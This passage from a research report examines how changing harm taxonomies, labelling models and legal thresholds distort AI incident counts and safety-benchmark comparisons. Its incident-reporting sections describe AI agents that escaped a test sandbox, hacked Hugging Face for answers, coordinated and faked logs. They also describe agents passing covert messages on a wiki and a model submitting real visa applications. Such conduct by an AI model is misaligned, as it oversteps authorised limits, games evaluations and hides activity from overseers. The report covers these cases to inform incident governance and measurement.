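| Severity of ten types of harm (MIT) | 2 | 0.31 | At least 0.31 |
| Risk level under the EU's AI Act (MIT) | 2 | 0.56 | At least 0.56, after revised instructions |
| Does the incident match the question about self-driving cars? | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Does it match the question about chatbots? | 4 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

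The MIT rows give the weighted kappa for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that did best overall. The other rows give the ordinary kappa for an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the two projects' scores aren't directly comparable.

The lowest score, 0.31, was for severity of harm, which matters for judging whether incidents are becoming more serious. A small change in average severity between two years would mean little if different people had rated each year. The pilot covered ten types of harm, so it didn't measure agreement on all 13 current categories.

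The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that language models can approach the reliability of expert reviewers, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. A human score of 0.31 is a low standard for a model to match. The team also gave the models an advantage by comparing them with labels that two people had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer errors than one person's first attempt. It also revised the instructions for the EU risk levels using the same ten incidents on which it then measured the improvement. The team plans a larger study with separate test incidents.

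The choice of model can change the totals even if the definitions stay the same. With the original instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the human consensus on EU risk levels less often than chance would predict. Models also differ in consistency. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69%. The team plans to relabel the whole database with a new model and new instructions. Relabeling everything will keep the years comparable, but charts made before and after the change may show different figures for the same year.

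In the other study, annotators agreed well on whether the harm in an incident matched the question, with kappas of 0.80 for self-driving cars and 0.87 for chatbots. They agreed less on whether the incident involved the right subject, with kappas of 0.67 for self-driving cars and 0.51 for chatbots. Even with a clear definition of the harm, then, annotators could still disagree about which vehicles or conversations to count.

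### Why might the count be rising?

A rising count can have four causes: AI systems do more harm each time people use them, people use AI more, journalists cover more of the harm, or the database's rules change. Mengesha and colleagues separate the first three. Adding the rules gives this equation:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harmful events per use × share of events that reach the database × entries per event

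An incident count is the product of AI use, harmful events per use, and database entries per event. Entries per event fall if editors merge advertisements into campaigns and rise if software splits one event into several. The total alone can't show which of the three changed. For example, the count could rise by 55%, as it did in 2025, even if AI became safer per use. This would happen if AI use doubled, harmful events per use fell by 30%, and a larger share of events reached the database, raising entries per event by 11%, since 2 × 0.7 × 1.11 = 1.55.

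Self-driving cars are the clearest case in which existing data can separate a change in harm from a change in use. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, so the count depends much less on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90%. But they estimated that the cars' annual mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

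The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because it was estimated from Waymo's announcements and Waymo's share of the industry, using the average of two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate fell whichever figure is used, provided companies reported the same kinds of crashes in both years.

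Self-harm involving chatbots is harder to assess. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
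| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | none |

By these estimates, harmful responses increased in total but decreased per conversation, while the number of database entries grew much faster than the total. More news coverage could explain part of that difference. But the 12 entries for 2025 also include three safety tests and three general accounts of the problem, so the entry count and the conversation estimates measure different things.

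The estimates also depend heavily on OpenAI's figures about its own users and models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot. If other companies' chatbots improved more slowly, the share of harmful responses fell less than the table suggests. After roughly allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, they estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation had risen. They left the remaining 31% unclassified.

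The method mostly fails for **scams and cyberattacks** because there is no good measure of how often attackers use AI. Attackers don't disclose it, and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues classified both deepfake scams and AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies as impossible to judge. For the attacks, they consulted annual reports by the telecommunications company Verizon. Recorded data breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between two successive periods, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may be due to yearly changes in which organisations supply Verizon's data, and the reports don't separate out attacks that used AI.

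This gap is serious because fake endorsements and similar scams are the largest recurring theme in the AI Incident Database's recent additions. The available data can't show whether these scams became more common, whether each one did more damage, or whether journalists and contributors noticed more of them.

The effect of news coverage on incident counts is also hard to isolate in other areas. Comparing two years removes this effect only if journalists and database contributors notice the same share of events in both. After a widely reported death or lawsuit, they may start to notice cases they would previously have missed. An independent source, such as mandatory crash reports or a survey of victims, can reveal such a change, but most harms in these databases have no such source.

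Rule changes should be the easiest cause to isolate, because the AI Incident Database publishes its reports and its editing guide. Researchers could have editors apply the old and new rules to the same sample of reports, as statisticians did with death certificates. Until they do, it is unknown how much of the 55% rise in recorded incidents in 2025 came from editors' decisions.

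## Do category changes redirect institutional attention?

In medicine, an official autism diagnosis made it possible to get services and research money. Harm categories could have a similar effect in AI safety, where companies test for the risks on their own lists and laws require them to report only certain incidents. It is harder to show that a category change redirected attention than that it changed a count. When an institution changes a label and its work at about the same time, a new government, a new law or a serious incident may have caused both. For several of the cases below, only the order of events is public.

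### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, as lowering a diagnostic threshold does, while horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. The term later spread horizontally to workplaces and the internet, and vertically to unintentional or one-off acts.

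Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety", when applied to AI, has expanded horizontally to new kinds of harm and vertically to less severe ones. They start from the usual definition in safety engineering, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. The horizontal additions include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, such as human extinction caused by an AI system that nobody can control. The vertical additions are milder psychological harms, such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot.

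Some of their evidence on these milder harms is weak. They cite a study in which more than a third of simulated users got worse after talking to character-based chatbots. Because the users were simulated, the figure gives little idea of how often real users come to harm.

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in a wider concept of harm. Risk managers consider more ways a system can hurt people, and developers have to specify which harms they mean. Specifying the harms should improve safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose.

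They name two problems, overload and conflict. After the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs too. Existential risk has caused a separate dispute because some researchers don't want to be associated with the philosophical movements that promote work on it.

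Fearnley and Habli also expect the boundaries of "safety" to influence funding, hiring and regulation. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how money or staff moved as the concept widened.

### Is safety engineering the right baseline?

Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for starting from the engineering definition: much AI safety research borrows its methods from safety engineering, international standards already use the definition, and its meaning is fairly clear.

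But concept creep is a change over time, and Fearnley and Habli's comparison is partly between two fields. An engineer who certifies car brakes may use "safety" just as engineers did 30 years ago, while AI researchers use the word for something else. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that their account includes this shift between contexts. They also rely on selected quotations, mostly from recent years. A better test would be to count how often the same community used each sense of the term in different years.

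This history depends on the baseline. Many of the people who first wrote about "AI safety" worried mainly about superintelligent machines, so by their usage existential risk is part of the original concept and biased hiring software was added later. Even under the engineering definition, existential risk isn't obviously a new kind of harm, because human extinction is an extreme harm to health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency, which engineers did not traditionally assess.

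The engineering definition is still useful as a fixed point for comparison. But concept creep describes only part of what institutions have done since 2025, because several have narrowed their lists.

### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its highest level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

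The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also introduced "research categories" for risks that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Persuasion was in neither set of categories. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and planned to address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

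Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society would have to do part of the work of countering AI persuasion but argued that OpenAI should still track it.

The published tests changed along with the list. OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, the safety report released with the model, included persuasion tests. In one, the model tried to talk another model into making a payment. The card for o3 and o4-mini came out in April, a day after the new framework, and its assessment of dangerous capabilities covered only the three tracked categories.

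This is fairly good evidence that the category determined which results OpenAI published, because the framework links tests to tracked categories. It is weaker evidence about attention across the company. OpenAI may have kept testing persuasion privately, or moved people from testing to misuse investigations. An investigation can catch a real influence campaign that a test would never reveal, but it doesn't produce a score for each new model. Readers of the system cards could therefore no longer check whether later models had become more persuasive.

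### Harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction, adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had built new evaluations with human participants. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still included the category.

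Google's published tests followed the category too. Its safety reports on the Gemini 2.5 models covered weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and deceptive alignment, while the report on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, added harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) later described a method for such tests:

1. Researchers recruit participants and measure their attitudes on a subject.
2. They randomly assign each person to material without AI, a chatbot with no explicit instruction to manipulate, or a chatbot that has one.
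3. They measure attitudes again, check whether behaviour changed, and tell participants what the study was about.

The method measures both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. OpenAI's payment test used two models, so it couldn't show how people would react.

This research began before the category existed. In a 2024 study, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the persuasiveness of Gemini models on human participants. The category probably turned an occasional research topic into a regular part of the safety reports.

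Regulation may explain the new category at least as well as new evidence does. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, two months before Google's update, and EU rules require developers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation, among other risks. Google presented the change as a result of its research, but the public record isn't enough to separate the two influences.

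### The category returns to OpenAI

The law's influence is clearer at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. Harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, is one of the framework's four risk categories. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the EU code is the likelier reason for including it.

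The label returned without a matching set of tests. The framework defines three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for harmful manipulation, and it calls the company's approach to that category "exploratory". OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. Anyone who compared only the headings of the OpenAI and Google documents would see the same category in both and might wrongly assume that both companies measured it.

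The definitions also differ from the 2023 persuasion category. A campaign that sent thousands of voters a false polling date would count as election interference under OpenAI's new definition. It might not have reached the highest level of the 2023 category, because voters need little persuading to believe a false date.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was changing its safeguards again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased Astra model might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

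Here an existing category may have helped direct money and staff, since the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act before Astra's release. But the hack was under investigation at the same time and would have put pressure on the company even without a cybersecurity category in the framework.

### Two renamed institutes

The UK's AI Safety Institute began with a broad remit. Fearnley and Habli quote a government document that listed manipulation, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

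The institute's new name doesn't reliably show what work it stopped. The institute continued to work on persuasion, though that sounds more like a social question than a security one. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the institute, published a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Bias did leave the official remit, but it is unclear how much work on bias the institute had been doing before. Counting its staff or projects by subject, before and after February 2025, would show whether any had shifted between subjects.

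In the United States, political priorities changed before the AI Safety Institute's name did. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. In March, WIRED reported that NIST, which housed the institute, had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to partner researchers and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The Commerce Department didn't rename the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until June, so the new name can't have caused the change in priorities.

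The centre kept some of its old work under the new name, including tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also took on the assessment of foreign AI systems, which reflected the administration's interests. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, that covered their performance, their security and whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

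The names may still have had effects of their own. Researchers who apply for grants or jobs respond to the words that funders use, and a project on fairness may be harder to propose to a "security" institute. Neither renaming is a good test of this, because both governments announced new priorities at the same time.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not originally ban them. The Digital Omnibus amendment added a ban that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December.

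In January 2026, before the new category was created, users of X's chatbot Grok were producing sexualised images of real women and children, and the Commission opened an investigation into X. This sequence suggests that public anger led lawmakers to create the category. But campaigners had warned about such apps for years, so the scandal may only have sped up a change that was already likely.

The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Lawmakers therefore added a ban aimed at one harm while delaying protection against others.

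It is too early to know whether the ban has changed enforcement or the number of apps.

### What companies must report

Public incident databases can record almost any event that fits their editors' rules. Legal reporting systems are narrower, because a company that fails to report may face a penalty. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

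California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the four types of incident.

| Type of incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm resulting from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
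| A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth type also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

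Late amendments had raised the threshold for reporting. According to the committee, lawmakers answered opponents' concerns partly by counting certain types of incident only if they "actually result in harm". A press release from the California State Senate suggested a broader requirement, listing major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies would have to report.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York also created an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce its law.

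The laws also cover only some models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that New York's definition depends on the money and computing power used for training and does not account for how much freedom an agent has or where people use it. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, a reporting system built around large developers might never receive a report.

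The EU's rules have a lower threshold for harm. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign up must report serious incidents by these deadlines:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

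A cybersecurity breach can qualify as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. Near misses don't need a separate report, but companies should include them as supporting data if they seem connected to a serious incident. Companies may combine similar incidents in one report if they occur close together, so the number of reports will not equal the number of incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

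A difficult case for the thresholds arose in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own test of AI agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

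Nobody was injured, so only California's fourth type of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions one by one:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills. It had not designed the test to see whether agents would attack another company, so this condition was arguably met.
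- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to show, because the damage was small and the link to a future disaster was indirect.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case for deception, although the third condition remains doubtful. They also show a weakness in the threshold, since officials could need an investigation to decide whether a company must report an event to them.

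State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Wiener has an interest in this conclusion, and no authority ever applied the bill to a real case because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites a European Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, reported their incidents to the EU before they became public. But this doesn't prove that EU law required a report. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and the main model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased.

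The code of practice supports a broader reading because it commits signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include testing. The agents also ran partly on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption would be harder to apply to that model if it was already on the market. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the number of EU reports may depend partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are.

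### Events with no clear legal category

A second OpenAI case caused less damage but was even harder to classify. For two months, the company's agents passed messages to one another on a dormant German wiki, producing about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the EU code's deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and the Commission would not say when it received the report.

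US federal agencies have since created a category that fits such cases better. In October 2026 they published voluntary guidance on a "super intelligence control incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits its operator set. Such an action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss".

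In Hoefer's example, an Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The table compares how the three events would likely be treated.

| Event | California | EU code | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold, according to the state | Resembles a serious cybersecurity breach, but the duty to report is disputed | Probably a control incident |
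| German wiki | Not covered, according to Mission Local | No clear deadline | Probably a control incident |
| Visa applications | Probably not covered | Probably no clear deadline | Probably a control incident |

The federal category depends on the cause of the behaviour. If an attacker had planted instructions that sent the model to the real visa site, the primary cause would be prompt injection, and the event would not be a control incident. Investigators would therefore have to find out why an agent crossed a boundary before they could count the case.

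### Did the legal threshold reduce attention?

The Hugging Face breach received much attention even though it did not qualify as a critical safety incident in California. The state's attorney general opened an investigation, legislators held a hearing, and members of Congress demanded records. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The breach and the two companies' decisions to disclose it drew this attention, and new categories and proposals for wider laws came afterwards.

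The legal label may matter more for what officials can learn. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. A mandatory report under California's law would not have filled this gap, because it must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have investigative powers as well as a lower threshold.

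GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Wider rules would probably reveal events that companies now keep private. They would also bring in many reports of minor events, and officials with limited staff might take longer to find the serious ones.

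Any such change would affect California's official statistics almost immediately. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If companies report only what the current law requires, the first summary will omit the Hugging Face breach. If lawmakers then lower the threshold, later summaries will include similar breaches, and the count could rise even if agents escape less often.

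## How could measurements stay comparable while categories change?

To help keep old and new figures comparable, anyone who revises a harm taxonomy can keep the raw material, classify a sample under both schemes, publish a crosswalk between the old and new categories, retain a fixed set of test items, and state the version, scorer and coverage beside every score. Each step has a drawback, and most depend on the raw material.

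### Keeping the prompts, responses and reports

The CDC's double coding of autism relied on stored descriptions of children's behaviour. The equivalent records are the full text of prompts and responses for a benchmark, and the reports for an incident database.

The history of Perspective API shows what such an archive makes possible. This free classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw retrained it several times without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a widely used set of about 99,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. About 10,000 prompts left the category and 232 entered it. (The paper calls this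 a 49% fall, but its own counts give 46%.)

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored responses of 37 language models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had accumulated scores from different versions of Perspective. This changed the toxicity rates of 13 models and caused 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place even though its responses were the same. The researchers recommend keeping a control set and rescoring it whenever a new model is added to a benchmark. If the control scores have changed, the older models need rescoring too.

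Texts can be rescored only while the scorer is available. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, partly to respect the restrictions on some datasets and partly to avoid spreading abusive language. Anyone who wants to reclassify the texts must get them from the original sources, and some posts may have disappeared. Benchmark makers have another reason to withhold their prompts, because developers can train on any that are published.

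### Double-coding 500 incidents

Suppose an incident database redefines its "fraud" category, and editors classify 500 archived incidents under both definitions.

| | Fraud under new definition | Not fraud under new definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud under old definition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not fraud under old definition | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

The comparability ratio is 130 / 100 = 1.3. It would also be 1.3 if all 100 old cases had stayed and 30 had joined them, or if the new category shared no cases with the old one. The database therefore needs to publish the full table, preferably with a row for every old category and a column for every new one.

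The full table also helps when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the 40 incidents that entered the fraud category are all deepfake endorsements, which the old scheme filed under "impersonation". The next year these double to 80 and everything else stays the same, so the new fraud count is 170. The old definition would still give 100, but dividing 170 by 1.3 gives about 131, a false rise of 31%. An analyst with the full table could see that the growth came from incidents the old category didn't cover.

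If the 500 incidents are a random sample from a larger archive, the ratio also has a sampling error. An approximate formula for paired data is:

standard error of log(ratio) = √((cases that left + cases that entered) / (old count × new count))

The standard error on the log scale is √(50 / 13,000), or about 0.062, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.47. A category with only five cases in the sample would have a much wider interval, so editors should double-code extra cases from rare categories.

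Some of the 50 moves may also result from inconsistent coding. Editors could estimate how many by classifying part of the sample twice under the old scheme. At ten minutes per incident, one pass through 500 incidents takes 83 hours, and every later revision requires another pass.

### GuardZoo: 15 categories from nine datasets

Language models can do much of this work, as they did for GuardZoo, a test set for guard models. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. Some of the datasets had overlapping categories under different names, and others had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The researchers matched the categories to produce a list of 19, then reduced it to 15 by merging some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Harms that often occur together can still be different,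 and anyone who later wants to count discrimination separately will have to relabel the conversations in the merged category.

Mo and colleagues thought that translating the old labels directly would introduce errors, so they relabelled everything. Three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, independently labelled each conversation as safe or unsafe and listed any categories it violated. The researchers accepted the models' labels only if all three matched on both points, which happened for 20,133 conversations (62%). People decided the labels for the other 12,327.

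The paper describes GuardZoo as "human-annotated", but models alone supplied most of the labels. It describes training and audits for the annotators but doesn't report an error rate for the unanimous labels or a rate of agreement between people. Three models can share a mistake, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation. It would have helped to have people review a small sample of the unanimous labels. For example, if they had reviewed 500 and overturned 10, that would imply about 400 errors among the 20,133. The GuardZoo paper also has no table comparing old labels with new ones, so readers can't see how many cases each category gained or lost.

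GuardZoo shows how poorly a guard model can perform on harm categories it wasn't trained on. Llama Guard 3 8B correctly separated safe from unsafe conversations 70% of the time, but its average F1 across the 15 categories was only 3.9%. Training on GuardZoo raised these figures to 88% and 69%. But the trained model's category F1 was 29% on two datasets left out of training, so much of what it had learned about the new categories did not carry over to conversations from other sources.

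*Omni-UBench* (2026), another guard model benchmark, translated labels directly where the definitions were compatible and relabelled only the rest. This saves work but assumes that the original annotators applied similar definitions in similar ways.

### Crosswalks and stable codes

A crosswalk lets people convert old records without reading them again. It works well if each old category fits entirely inside one new category. In the 500-incident example, a crosswalk from old fraud to new fraud would misfile 10 incidents and miss 40. The crosswalk would be more useful if it also gave the share of each old category that goes to each new one, such as 90% of old fraud cases going to new fraud, but those figures come from double coding.

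Crosswalks that map one governance framework to another have a similar weakness, which can make them fail without anyone noticing. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares an ISO/IEC standard, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. It finds that most existing crosswalks match individual controls without considering differences in legal status or in what counts as a risk.

Stable codes prevent simpler errors. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) gives each category a permanent web identifier, so adding a category doesn't renumber the others, as it did in Llama Guard and the OWASP list. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) also calls for unique identifiers and, ideally, mappings to other incident taxonomies. Many taxonomies lack these features. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), MIT provides its taxonomy as spreadsheets rather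 than in a machine-readable format. Even a permanent code can mislead if maintainers change the category's definition, so a redefined category needs a new code.

### A fixed core of test items

Exam boards sometimes repeat questions from one year to the next, which helps them distinguish a harder exam from a weaker class. Benchmark makers could likewise keep a core of prompts in every version and replace the others. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, places the results on a common scale:

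probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level on the trait being tested, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models. If a is 2 and b is 0, a model with θ = 0 gives a safe response half the time and a model with θ = 1 does so 88% of the time. Once researchers have estimated a and b for the core items, they can estimate θ for new models even if the rest of the benchmark has changed.

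Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to results from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Three traits (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and what they call contextual harm) explained 77% of the differences between language models, compared with 47% for a single trait. Three fixed tests of 25 items each were enough to recover the three traits, so a core set of items can take little compute to run.

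But these traits are not harm categories. The researchers chose items that separate models well, and a core chosen this way might contain nothing about elections. It could show that a model had become stricter overall without measuring how the model handles false polling dates. The core also can't supply earlier results for a category created after the core was written.

Core items can also become less useful over time, because developers may train on them or new models may pass them all. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a separate set of core items for each category but acknowledges that future models may fall outside the range these items can measure. When that happens, its method generates new items near the model's limit and links them to the old scale.

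Linking two versions also requires enough models that have been tested on both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared two versions of a METR capability test, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Only seven systems in Costa's data had results on both versions. If the revision had multiplied every result by the same factor, the slope between the two sets of results on a logarithmic scale would be 1. It was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A system with twice another's result on the old version would therefore have about 2.3 times its result on the new one, so no single conversion factor would be right for both systems. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared systems. Outsiders cannot identify any system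 tested on both versions of the MLCommons safety benchmark.

### What to print beside a score

Stating the version, scorer and coverage takes almost no effort. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and makes ten recommendations. One is to list the risks that a benchmark leaves out; only 34% of the benchmarks did this. Another is to record the exact model versions, judge prompts and scoring rubrics. The paper's case study of AIR 2024 found that the benchmark's makers named GPT-4o as the judge but did not fully record its settings.

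A model's name may not be enough to identify which version produced a measurement. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, uses an alias ending in "latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the company can change the model behind it. They contrast this with a widely used open-source testing tool from the research group EleutherAI, where contributors raise a test's version number whenever they make a change that stops new results from being comparable with old ones.

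A full statement of a score might read "6% unsafe; version 1.0; 12 hazards with 1,000 prompts each; accuracy of advice not tested", followed by the judge model's exact version, the cut-off and the date. These details would let readers see why two scores aren't comparable, but would not make them comparable.

### When the labelling model changes

Replacing the model that assigns labels can change the counts as much as redefining a category can. The best measurements of this effect come from models that grade papers, essays and research proposals, so the effect on harm labels could be larger or smaller.

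*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same conference submissions. The share they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on essays. All five changed how severely the models marked, but the newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient.

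Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three changes that can occur when a new judge model replaces an old one. A shift in the average score is the easiest to correct. If the new judge ranks the items in a different order, the old items need rescoring. If it no longer distinguishes between items, it should not be used. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score, even though its written comments were still specific to each proposal. They suggest first testing a new judge on a set of known items, which takes about 200 model calls.

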